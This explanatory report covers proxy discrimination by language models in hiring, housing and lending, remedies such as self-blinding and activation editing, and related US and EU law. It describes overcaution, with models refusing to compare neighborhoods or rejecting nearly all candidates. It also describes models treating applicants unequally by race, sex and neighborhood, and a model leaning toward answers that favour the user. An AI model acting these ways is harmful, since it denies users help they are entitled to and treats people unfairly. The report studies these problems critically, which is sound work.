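The two easiest remedies, deleting a field and telling the model to ignore it, are the least reliable. Researchers have had better results from consulting a copy of the model that never saw the information, editing the model's activations, and choosing the least discriminatory of many equally accurate models. But most of the tests on language models used explicit statements of race or sex, or names that suggest them. A remedy that stops a model from reacting to a name may not change its preference for developers over home health aides.

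### Deleting or replacing the category

Deleting input fields is a common remedy in lending. In Black and colleagues' interviews, most participants who described searching for a fairer model said they mainly removed one field at a time and retrained the model.

This method is limited because other fields can carry the same information. Suppose the employer in the shortlisting example deletes everyone's occupation, but 90% of the developers and 10% of the aides list a programming language among their skills. If the model now shortlists 60% of those who list one and 30% of everyone else, it shortlists 52% of the men and 38% of the women. The gap shrinks only from 18 points to about 14.

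Deletion also discards whatever the field truthfully indicated, as hiding neighborhood names did with information about crime in the safety study.

Replacing the category with the quantity it stands for is often better. An employer can give the model scores from a programming test, and a landlord can give it a record of past rent payments. The category also has to be removed from the prompt, because GPT-4o-mini still marked down mostly Hispanic neighborhoods when the prompt gave both the neighborhood's name and its crime rank. The main drawback is having to collect the new data, which may contain biases of its own.

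Sometimes a developer can change what a model predicts without collecting new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) cites research on models trained on US tax data, which had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover rather than whether there was fraud.

### Adjusting a field instead of deleting it

Sharma proposes a compromise for fields that reveal group membership but also help a model predict. For example, a long credit history can reveal that someone is old. A lender could cap the recorded length at some number of years to hide the oldest applicants while keeping the difference between short and medium histories.

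Sharma's feature adjuster learns such changes automatically. It calculates a correction for each person from their other fields, leaving out any that are proxies themselves, and adds it to the original value:

- adjusted value = original value + *g*(other fields)

A computer searches for the function *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

- *M*² + *λ* × (average squared correction)

*M* approximates the field's proxy capacity after the adjustment, meaning the highest share of group members in any part of its range. The exact share jumps whenever a person crosses from one part of the range to another, so Sharma uses a smooth version that the computer can reduce in small steps. The number *λ* sets the penalty for changing the data, so a higher *λ* leads to smaller corrections. Training the adjuster requires data on group membership, but using it does not.

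Sharma tested the method on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The lowest levels of education revealed membership in the census category "some other race", which made up about 12% of the data. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen lower earner.) The table shows how much of education's contribution to AUC each alternative to deletion kept.

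| Version of the education field | Highest group share | Strength of evidence (*B*) | Contribution to AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 3.2 | 100% |
| Adjusted, *λ* = 0.2 | 24% | 2.4 | 89% |
| Adjusted, *λ* = 0.05 | 16% | 1.5 | 77% |
| Adjusted, *λ* = 0.001 | 14% | 1.2 | 51% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 2.6 | 11% |

The adjuster clearly beats random noise, which obscures useful information as well as revealing information. But the correction depends only on fields that the prediction model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original field, even though the adjusted field would look harmless on its own. The main results also cover only proxy capacity and accuracy, not whether decisions about the two groups became more equal.

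The method works better for numbers and ordered levels than for job titles, because a title such as "home health aide" has no numerical value to adjust. For language models, Sharma suggests rewriting any text that reveals the writer's group, perhaps by turning dialect into standard English, but has not tested this. Rewriting could also change the applicant's meaning.

### Telling the model to ignore it

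Early tests of instructions as a remedy were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, about people of different ages, races and genders. The model treated women and nonwhite people more favorably than a 60-year-old white man, and older people less favorably.

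Two added instructions worked particularly well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal. The other said the profile included demographic details only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine a version without them. With either one, the average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into about 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones, so the instructions hadn't just made the model give everyone the same answer.

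Instructions against bias did less well in later tests. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring gaps with realistic prompts even though every prompt contained one of four such instructions. The gap reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. In the mortgage audit, no instruction helped all four models.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether instructions make a model answer as it would have if it hadn't been told a person's race or gender. They adapted 65 of the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and wrote a blind version of each, which left out race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun. They measured, in log-odds, how far each model's answers were from its answers to the blind versions.

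| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Decide as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy added after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 79%. Every instruction increased the distance, and asking the model to imagine not knowing increased it most. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all three instructions. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 switched from favoring men to favoring women by a larger margin when Christian and Mazor asked it to decide as if it didn't know.

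### Why imagining ignorance fails

Withholding an applicant's race from a model requires no estimate of the model's bias. If the model is given the applicant's race, it must estimate how far and in which direction that information shifted its answer, then reverse the shift. Suppose its answer would be 1.0 in log-odds without the applicant's race and 1.5 with it. If the model wrongly estimates that race added 2.0, it will correct its answer to −0.5, which is further from 1.0 than the uncorrected answer was and turns a likely yes into a likely no.

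Christian and Mazor compare this to hindsight bias in people, who are poor at estimating what they would have thought before they learned how something turned out. The comparison fits the last row of the table, where the model was given a clean copy of the scenario and still couldn't answer as if it had seen nothing else. Some of the distance may have another cause, though, because the blind prompts contained no instruction, and mentioning discrimination could shift answers by itself. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say yes to everyone when told not to discriminate.

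### Consulting a copy that doesn't know

In self-blinding, the model removes the sensitive details from the prompt, sends the result to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer before deciding, so it doesn't have to imagine what it would decide without those details. When Christian and Mazor supplied answers to properly redacted prompts, both models mostly followed them. This brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than any other method did, and left no significant differences between groups.

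The models were much worse at doing the whole procedure themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy of itself only 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24%. When they did, Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its requests to the copy and GPT-4.1 in 33%. An employer would do better to have ordinary software redact every application and send only the redacted version to the model. That also avoids the cost and delay of running the model twice.

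Self-blinding leaves a record, so an auditor can read what the blinded copy received and see whether the first model overruled its answer. In a separate test on disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded copy's answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

Self-blinding does little to correct a preference between neutral categories. Even if the prompt given to a copy of the model omits an applicant's sex, it can still say that the applicant is a home health aide. Redacting the occupation too would amount to deletion, with the same loss of information.

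### Editing the model's activations

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring decisions also removes information, but from the model's activations instead of its prompt. For the race direction, and again for the gender direction, the formula is:

- edited activations = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *h* is the original activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. If *h* is (2, 1) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2. With a midpoint of 1.5, the edited activations are (1.7, 0.6), which score 1.5. The edit applies to every token at every layer.

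The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in all four open models, and usually below 1. Its success on real résumés is encouraging because the directions came from invented scenarios. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that cut bias by only about half and carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

The loss of general ability varied by model. Performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the scores to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An exam like MMLU doesn't measure whether a model can still recognize the best applicants.

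The edit requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give their customers. It would also remove only the part of a category preference that depends on inferred race or sex. If it narrowed the preference for developers from 30 points to 20, the gap between groups in the shortlisting example would still be 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 points.

### Searching among equally accurate models

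Two models can be right equally often and still be wrong about different people. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women who apply would do the job well. An employer could choose between these two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good male applicants shortlisted | 45 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Other men shortlisted | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Good female applicants shortlisted | 35 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
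| Other women shortlisted | 5 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Selection rate ratio | 40 / 60 = 0.67 | 48 / 52 = 0.92 |

Both models are 80% accurate and shortlist 80 good applicants, but only Model B passes the four-fifths guideline. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to choose Model B. Black and colleagues (2024) argue that equally accurate models with less disparity almost always exist, and that companies should have to make a reasonable search for them before using a model with a disparate impact. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so comparing those versions for disparity adds little work.

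A company may not adopt an alternative even after one is found. Upstart, the lender where Sharma works, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and tried different combinations of the model's inputs and training settings. Several alternatives had smaller disparities and performed within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. The work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. The company also rejected the monitor's approach, arguing that it would make its models unacceptably inaccurate.

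The lenders that Black and colleagues studied had similar internal arguments. A few built thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1% or 2% loss in performance, but many would accept almost none. One participant found this inconsistent, because companies may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. Participants said they searched for alternative models mainly because regulators expected it. That incentive may now be weaker, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation.

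### How far a search can go

A perfectly accurate model can't select two groups at the same rate if one contains a larger share of good applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when this limit matters. In a simplified version of their analysis, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do the job well. Shortlisting 50 of each means rejecting at least 10 men who would do well and accepting at least 10 women who wouldn't, so a model with equal selection rates can be at most 90% accurate. An employer whose model is 80% accurate can't blame this limit for the gap in its selection rates. However, the calculation shows only that a better set of decisions exists, not that any model could learn to make those decisions from the available data.

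Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory alternative can take an impractical amount of computing, although someone with full information about the population can feasibly find a close approximation. An alternative may also look good only on the data used to choose it. For example, a model could memorize two sets of past applicants, achieve perfect accuracy on one and equal selection rates on the other, and still fail with new applicants.

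They trained up to 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records and tested it on another. On census data, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more accurate, while a simpler statistical model became less accurate. On a small German credit dataset, the search produced no significant improvement.

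Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the objection that such a search could go on forever. A company can stop once:

- value of reducing disparity by one unit × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of training that model

The company doesn't know the expected reduction in disparity, so Hays and colleagues' method calculates an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In their experiments, each new model after about the 60th reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. They trained about 4 million small models, each on at most 3,000 records, for an estimated $165 of computing. They expect that larger datasets would make training more expensive and might make the gains smaller.

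An employer that uses a commercial language model usually can't retrain the model hundreds of times, but can compare different models, prompts and sets of fields. Each comparison requires running many applications through the model and knowing which applicants would have done well. The employer should also repeat the test with the exact prompt it plans to use.

### When a remedy overcorrects

Karvonen and Marks, like Tamkin and colleagues, found gaps that mostly favored women and nonwhite applicants. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or training meant to counter racism and sexism may have generalized into a preference for certain groups.

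Overcorrection can disadvantage some people without helping those whom a proxy hurts. Suppose the employer in the original shortlisting example shortlists all 20 female developers instead of 12 to close the gap. The women's rate rises from 36% to 44%, but the 80 female aides are no better off. Male developers, who still have a 60% chance, now have a strong complaint of intentional discrimination. Similarly, a model that favors Black names and penalizes African American English may look balanced on average while treating many individuals unfairly, favoring some and penalizing others.

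### Who pays when a model refuses to compare

A model could avoid all these problems by refusing to compare places or jobs, but this removes the group gap in its answers only trivially, as rejecting every candidate would. Claude 4 Sonnet came close to rejecting everyone when Karvonen and Marks told it to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of these experiments tracked what users did after a refusal, so the drawbacks of refusing can only be inferred.

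A chatbot's refusal to compare neighborhoods matters little to a buyer with an estate agent and local friends, but it matters more to someone moving from another country who can't visit first and may turn to a website with worse biases. If a model refused to rank 200 job applicants, the employer would need about 17 hours to read their applications at five minutes each, and the applicants would then face whatever biases the recruiters have.

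Selective refusal could be worse for residents than full refusal. If a chatbot described most of a city's neighborhoods but declined to discuss the mostly Hispanic ones, renters and customers might avoid those areas as they would if the chatbot had given them a low safety rating.

A better response to "Which neighborhood is best?" is usually to ask what the user needs and then compare rents, commuting times or other measured quantities. The housing audits offer some support for this, since advice varied less by race when buyers stated a budget and a maximum commute. The user has to answer an extra question, and the approach works less well for vague criteria such as "good schools", which the model still has to interpret.

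## Who is legally answerable for a language model's preferences?

An employer that shortlists applicants with a language model is answerable for the shortlist, just as it would be if a recruiter had written it. The company that sold the software may be answerable too, and US courts have begun to work out when. The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable. Probably nobody is liable under discrimination law when a chatbot merely tells a user that one neighborhood is nicer than another.

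### Decisions, advice and opinions

US discrimination statutes regulate certain decisions by certain people. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, the Fair Housing Act to selling, renting and financing homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to lending. None exempts a decision because software made it. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several federal agencies confirmed that their authority covered automated systems. If a landlord ranks tenants with a model that gives lower scores to home health aides, that preference is legally part of the landlord's decision.

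Liability for advice is less certain. An estate agent who steers buyers by race breaks the Fair Housing Act. Samad and colleagues point out that users can now search Zillow's listings inside ChatGPT, so a chatbot can do part of an agent's work. A listings company whose chatbot sent Black and white buyers to different districts would be a plausible defendant. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a general-purpose chatbot's advice on where to live when nobody involved is selling or renting anything.

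Title VII defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or job opportunities for workers. A job-matching service that pointed women toward nursing and men toward software might meet this definition, but a chatbot that gave the same advice to a student choosing a degree probably wouldn't. The chatbot's advice could still do as much to keep the two occupations segregated by sex.

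Opinions that a model gives in open conversation mostly fall outside these laws. When Kerche and colleagues made a ChatGPT model choose which neighborhoods have more ignorant residents, the answers were insulting but denied nobody a job, a home or a loan. Consumer protection law might still apply. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to treat AI outputs with "ideologically motivated distortions" as deceptive, according to *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* by Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the plan. The group fears that the FTC would punish companies for correcting a model's bias.

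European law comes closer to covering chatbot conversations, because the Racial Equality Directive applies to services offered to the public as well as to jobs and housing. A user who got worse answers because of their ethnic origin might have a claim against the company that runs the chatbot. Someone who merely lived in a district that the chatbot rated badly would find it harder to sue.

### Employer, vendor and developer

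Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a vendor builds a screening product on it, and an employer subscribes to it. The employer has the clearest duty, because it can't escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else. It also often decides which fields the model sees and how the prompt describes the company. In the hiring audits, that description alone could create a racial gap.

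The vendor's liability depends on what the employer has delegated, because Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that a vendor can be an agent if its tool itself recommends some candidates and rejects others, since the vendor is then doing the employer's traditional work. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule.

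The judge tested this reasoning on a hypothetical case of proxy discrimination, in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but its customers don't. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, apparently nobody would be.

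The order doesn't address the developer of an underlying model. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model supplies the judgment instead of applying the employer's rule. But the developer may not know that anyone is using the model to hire, and the employer has delegated the screening to the vendor. A developer that marketed its model for ranking résumés would be more exposed to liability. It is also unsettled whether an employer that pastes résumés straight into a chatbot has delegated hiring to the chatbot's developer or only used a tool.

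### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

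In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Workday objected that he had not identified a specific practice, because its tools vary from customer to customer. Lin replied that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tools shared a common component, given how many different employers had rejected him. She dismissed his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them.

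Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowledge was not enough, as in *Feeney*. He had more success with his allegation that such tools can infer race from a zip code, a college or membership in certain groups. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could tell he was Black and over 40 from his Morehouse degree and 1995 graduation.

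In May 2025 she approved a collective action on the age claims, which allows other rejected applicants to join. Workday had objected that there might be hundreds of millions of such applicants. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees.

That May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The plaintiffs may therefore have to produce their own evidence of how the tools treat different groups.

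On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act could not protect people who live outside California and apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it could, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the screening, so Workday's liability doesn't have to depend on its customers' liability.

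In the same ruling, Lin allowed the plaintiffs to proceed with a claim that the tools screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites gaps in employment history as an example. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

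In these rulings, the court decided that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, could be illegal. It did not find that Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone, and other courts are free to reject the agency theory. Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring, which would weaken the agency theory if the evidence supports it. It also said that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. This reply is weaker against a claim about proxies, because a person's college and previous occupation are qualifications that can also indicate race or sex.

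### What the federal government has changed

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since acted in each of the main fields.

| Field | Federal action | Status in December 2026 | Can private plaintiffs sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Justice Department opinion on Title VII, June 9, 2026 | Issued as advice, with the statute unchanged | Yes |
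| Housing, including mortgages | Proposal to remove the housing department's rule, January 14, 2026 | Apparently still a proposal | Yes |
| Credit | Amended Regulation B, published April 22, 2026 | Final, with a start date of July 21, 2026 | Unsettled |
| Programs that receive federal funds | Justice Department's Title VI rule, December 2025 | Final | No, and they couldn't before |

An agency can stop investigating, drop its cases and rewrite its regulations. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute. The effect of an agency's change therefore depends on whether disparate impact liability comes from a statute, a court's reading of one, or only the agency's regulations.

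Congress wrote disparate impact liability for employment into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's June opinion leaves private lawsuits and Supreme Court precedent in place, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating cases based solely on disparate impact from September 30, 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. Those guidelines, issued in 1978, contain the four-fifths guideline. Courts could still use that ratio as evidence if the guidelines were rescinded.

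Applicants lose a public investigator, so those challenging a language model would have to pay for their own experts and persuade a court to give them access to the model.

In housing, the liability rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the Fair Housing Act. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposes to remove its discriminatory effects rule and leave interpretation to the courts, which no longer have to defer to agencies. It gave the public 30 days to comment instead of the usual 60, partly because it believes the change would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. But state attorneys general warned that removing the rule would confuse housing providers and weaken deterrence (Orrick, *State attorneys general oppose HUD proposal to rescind discriminatory effects standard*, 2026). Samad and colleagues reported in June 2026 that HUD had not adopted a final rule.

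By contrast, the Supreme Court has read Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal funds, to prohibit only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department could therefore remove the disparate impact provisions by changing its regulations. National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* confirms that the rule removing them is final. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce those provisions since 2001, so federal enforcement was the main remaining remedy. If a police department with Justice Department grants used a model that rated some neighborhoods as more dangerous, the Justice Department would now need evidence of intent to challenge that use under Title VI.

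Credit is the most uncertain field, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now says the Act does not, for the first time in nearly 50 years. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The Illinois Attorney General and others argue that Congress intended to cover discriminatory effects when it amended the Act in 1976. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's view.

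The dispute matters most for car loans, credit cards and other borrowing unrelated to housing. If a mortgage model gave lower scores to applicants from mostly Hispanic neighborhoods, a borrower could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but if a car loan model did the same, the borrower might have no federal disparate impact claim.

In August 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate impact claims in any context. It also modified obligations from earlier cases involving car dealers. It will still pursue intentional credit discrimination, and its statement does not override state law.

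### The administration's case and the reply

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion from June, bases a constitutional objection on the old worry about quotas. It argues that the government may not pressure employers into race-based decisions that the Constitution forbids the government itself to make. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit.

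The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact liability only to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job related unless they were arbitrary. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* adds that when analysts estimate race from surnames and addresses, the disparity from which they infer discrimination is itself an estimate.

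Fourteen state attorneys general reply in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact doctrine is constitutional and reaches only unjustified harm. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a model can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that the doctrine makes the employer show that the screening measures what the job requires. Burrows adds that this protects workers of all backgrounds. The FTC doubts that white people and men can bring disparate impact claims, but the Third Circuit revived a white applicant's claim in *Meditz*.

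*Ricci* partly supports both sides. It shows that fear of a lawsuit can push an employer into acting on race. But New Haven lost because it had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the exam results, so the law already restrains an employer that reacts to a disparity this way. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that holding but maintains that the pressure remains.

If courts accepted the administration's reading, few of the preferences that language models pick up from their training text would be unlawful, because courts looking for hidden intent would usually find none. Software that employers buy to save time would also easily meet the "convenient" standard. An employer could defend a preference for nearby neighborhoods by saying that local workers are more punctual, which is the kind of unsupported claim that lost in *Harrison*. To accept that defense, courts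 would have to drop the demand for evidence that they made in cases such as *El*.

### State rules on AI and proxies

Illinois has the most direct rule on places. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An employer whose model favored certain zip codes would risk violating both prohibitions. The second names only zip codes, so a preference based on neighborhood names or occupations would have to be challenged under the first. It is also unclear whether an employer uses a zip code "as a proxy" whenever the zip code correlates with race, or only when someone chose it for that reason.

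California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 1, 2025, cover more categories. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, which could include a neighborhood, a university or an occupation. They do not specify how close the correlation must be, so lawyers could argue over whether an occupation that is 80% women counts as a proxy for sex. A preference based on a proxy is unlawful only if it discriminates and the employer has no adequate defense.

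The regulations also treat testing for bias, or a failure to test, as relevant evidence. This gives companies a reason to test, but a company that relies on good results would probably have to waive the privilege that protected Workday's data. The June ruling in *Mobley* may extend California law to applicants in other states when a vendor screens them from California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

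Colorado's 2024 AI Act covers important decisions in lending, housing, insurance and other areas, as well as employment. NAAG's *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the original act covers disparate impact as well as discriminatory treatment, so it could apply to a preference among neighborhoods or jobs. Organizations that use high-risk systems must take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which was still the planned date in April, but the act may have been amended since.

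Texas takes the opposite approach. Its AI statute, as quoted in the National Law Review, provides that a disparate impact alone does not demonstrate intent to discriminate. An employer there could use a model with a strong preference among neighborhoods without liability under the statute unless someone proved intent, but could still face a private claim under Title VII.

States can also apply older laws to models. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes a Massachusetts settlement over software that assessed loan applicants. The state said that a model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by considering the average default rate at each applicant's college. A settlement does not establish liability, but this one shows that a regulator can treat a preference among colleges as a disparate impact problem.

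### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must examine its training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. An organization that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant.

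These duties would require the provider of a hiring system to look for biased preferences among neighborhoods or occupations, but the Act does not itself ban such preferences. Their lawfulness depends on the rules about indirect discrimination. A private landlord's ranking of tenants is not itself on the Act's high-risk list, although a credit assessment used in the ranking could be.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. Unless the postponement became law, the original date stands. The existing bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply in either case.

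Under the Act, an employer can become the provider of a general-purpose chatbot if it uses the chatbot to rank applicants and the developer never intended that use. This is because the employer has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It then takes on the provider's duties, including those on bias, and might have to examine a model whose training data it has never seen.

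## When is a preference among neutral categories justified?

Almost every category correlates with some protected group. Golfers, dog owners and people with chemistry degrees differ from the rest of the population in age, sex, race or religion, if only slightly. If it were wrong to prefer one category to another whenever they contain different mixes of people, almost no preference would be justified. A hospital couldn't prefer experienced surgeons to beginners, who are younger on average and more often women, and a chatbot couldn't recommend one restaurant over another, because their owners and customers differ too.

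This objection defeats the ban, but not the more modest position that a preference needs a justification if it burdens a protected group. How strong the justification must be depends on the size of the gap between groups, the stakes, how relevant the category is to the purpose, and whether an alternative is available.

Most correlations produce tiny gaps between groups. Suppose that 6% of male applicants and 3% of female applicants mention chess as a hobby, and that a model shortlists chess players 10 percentage points more often than other applicants. The group gap is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3 of a percentage point, compared with 18 points in the shortlisting example. An auditor can set many categories aside without testing the model, because a composition gap of two points can't produce a group gap of more than two points, however strong the preference. But twenty hobbies that each favored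 men by 0.3 points could together produce a gap of about six points, so the auditor should also check the overall result.

The stakes of a preference depend partly on how many decisions it affects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary treatment by one decision maker is often not morally wrong, but becomes wrong when the same system shuts people out of a wide range of opportunities. Suppose a home health aide applies to ten employers and has a 30% chance of making each shortlist. If ten recruiters judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the aide is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten employers use one model that treats the application the same way every time, the chance is 70%.

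A preference is easier to justify when the category is relevant to the decision. A surgeon's experience bears directly on an operation, unlike the surgeon's interest in golf. Relevance also depends on the purpose, since experience as a developer matters for a programming job and for few others. Even a relevant category is hard to defend if the employer could easily measure what it stands for. But if nobody has found a better measure, a rough indicator may be the fairest option, because recruiters without it may rely on something worse, such as whom the applicant knows.

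None of this sets an exact threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a three-point gap in tenant selection needs justification. The "reasonable care" standard in negligence law has no exact threshold either, but courts apply it every day.

### Can a preference be wrong if nobody intended it?

On one view, discrimination means treating people differently because of their race or sex, so a preference between occupations isn't discrimination unless someone chose it for that reason. Legal scholars call this view anticlassification. Chief Justice Roberts expressed it in a 2007 case about school assignments, arguing that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop sorting people by race. In the shortlisting example, a female aide has the same 30% chance as a male one, so on this view nobody has suffered sex discrimination, although the employer may have a bad model.

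The 20 male aides are the best argument for this position. If the preference for developers is baseless, it treats them exactly as unfairly as the 80 female aides, so being a woman seems to add nothing to the complaint. A critic can answer that baseless preferences tend to cancel out when some favor women and others favor men, but if most favor men, women as a group fall behind even though no decision singles them out. This answer assumes that most of language models' baseless preferences favor men, which is uncertain because audits have found preferences in both directions.

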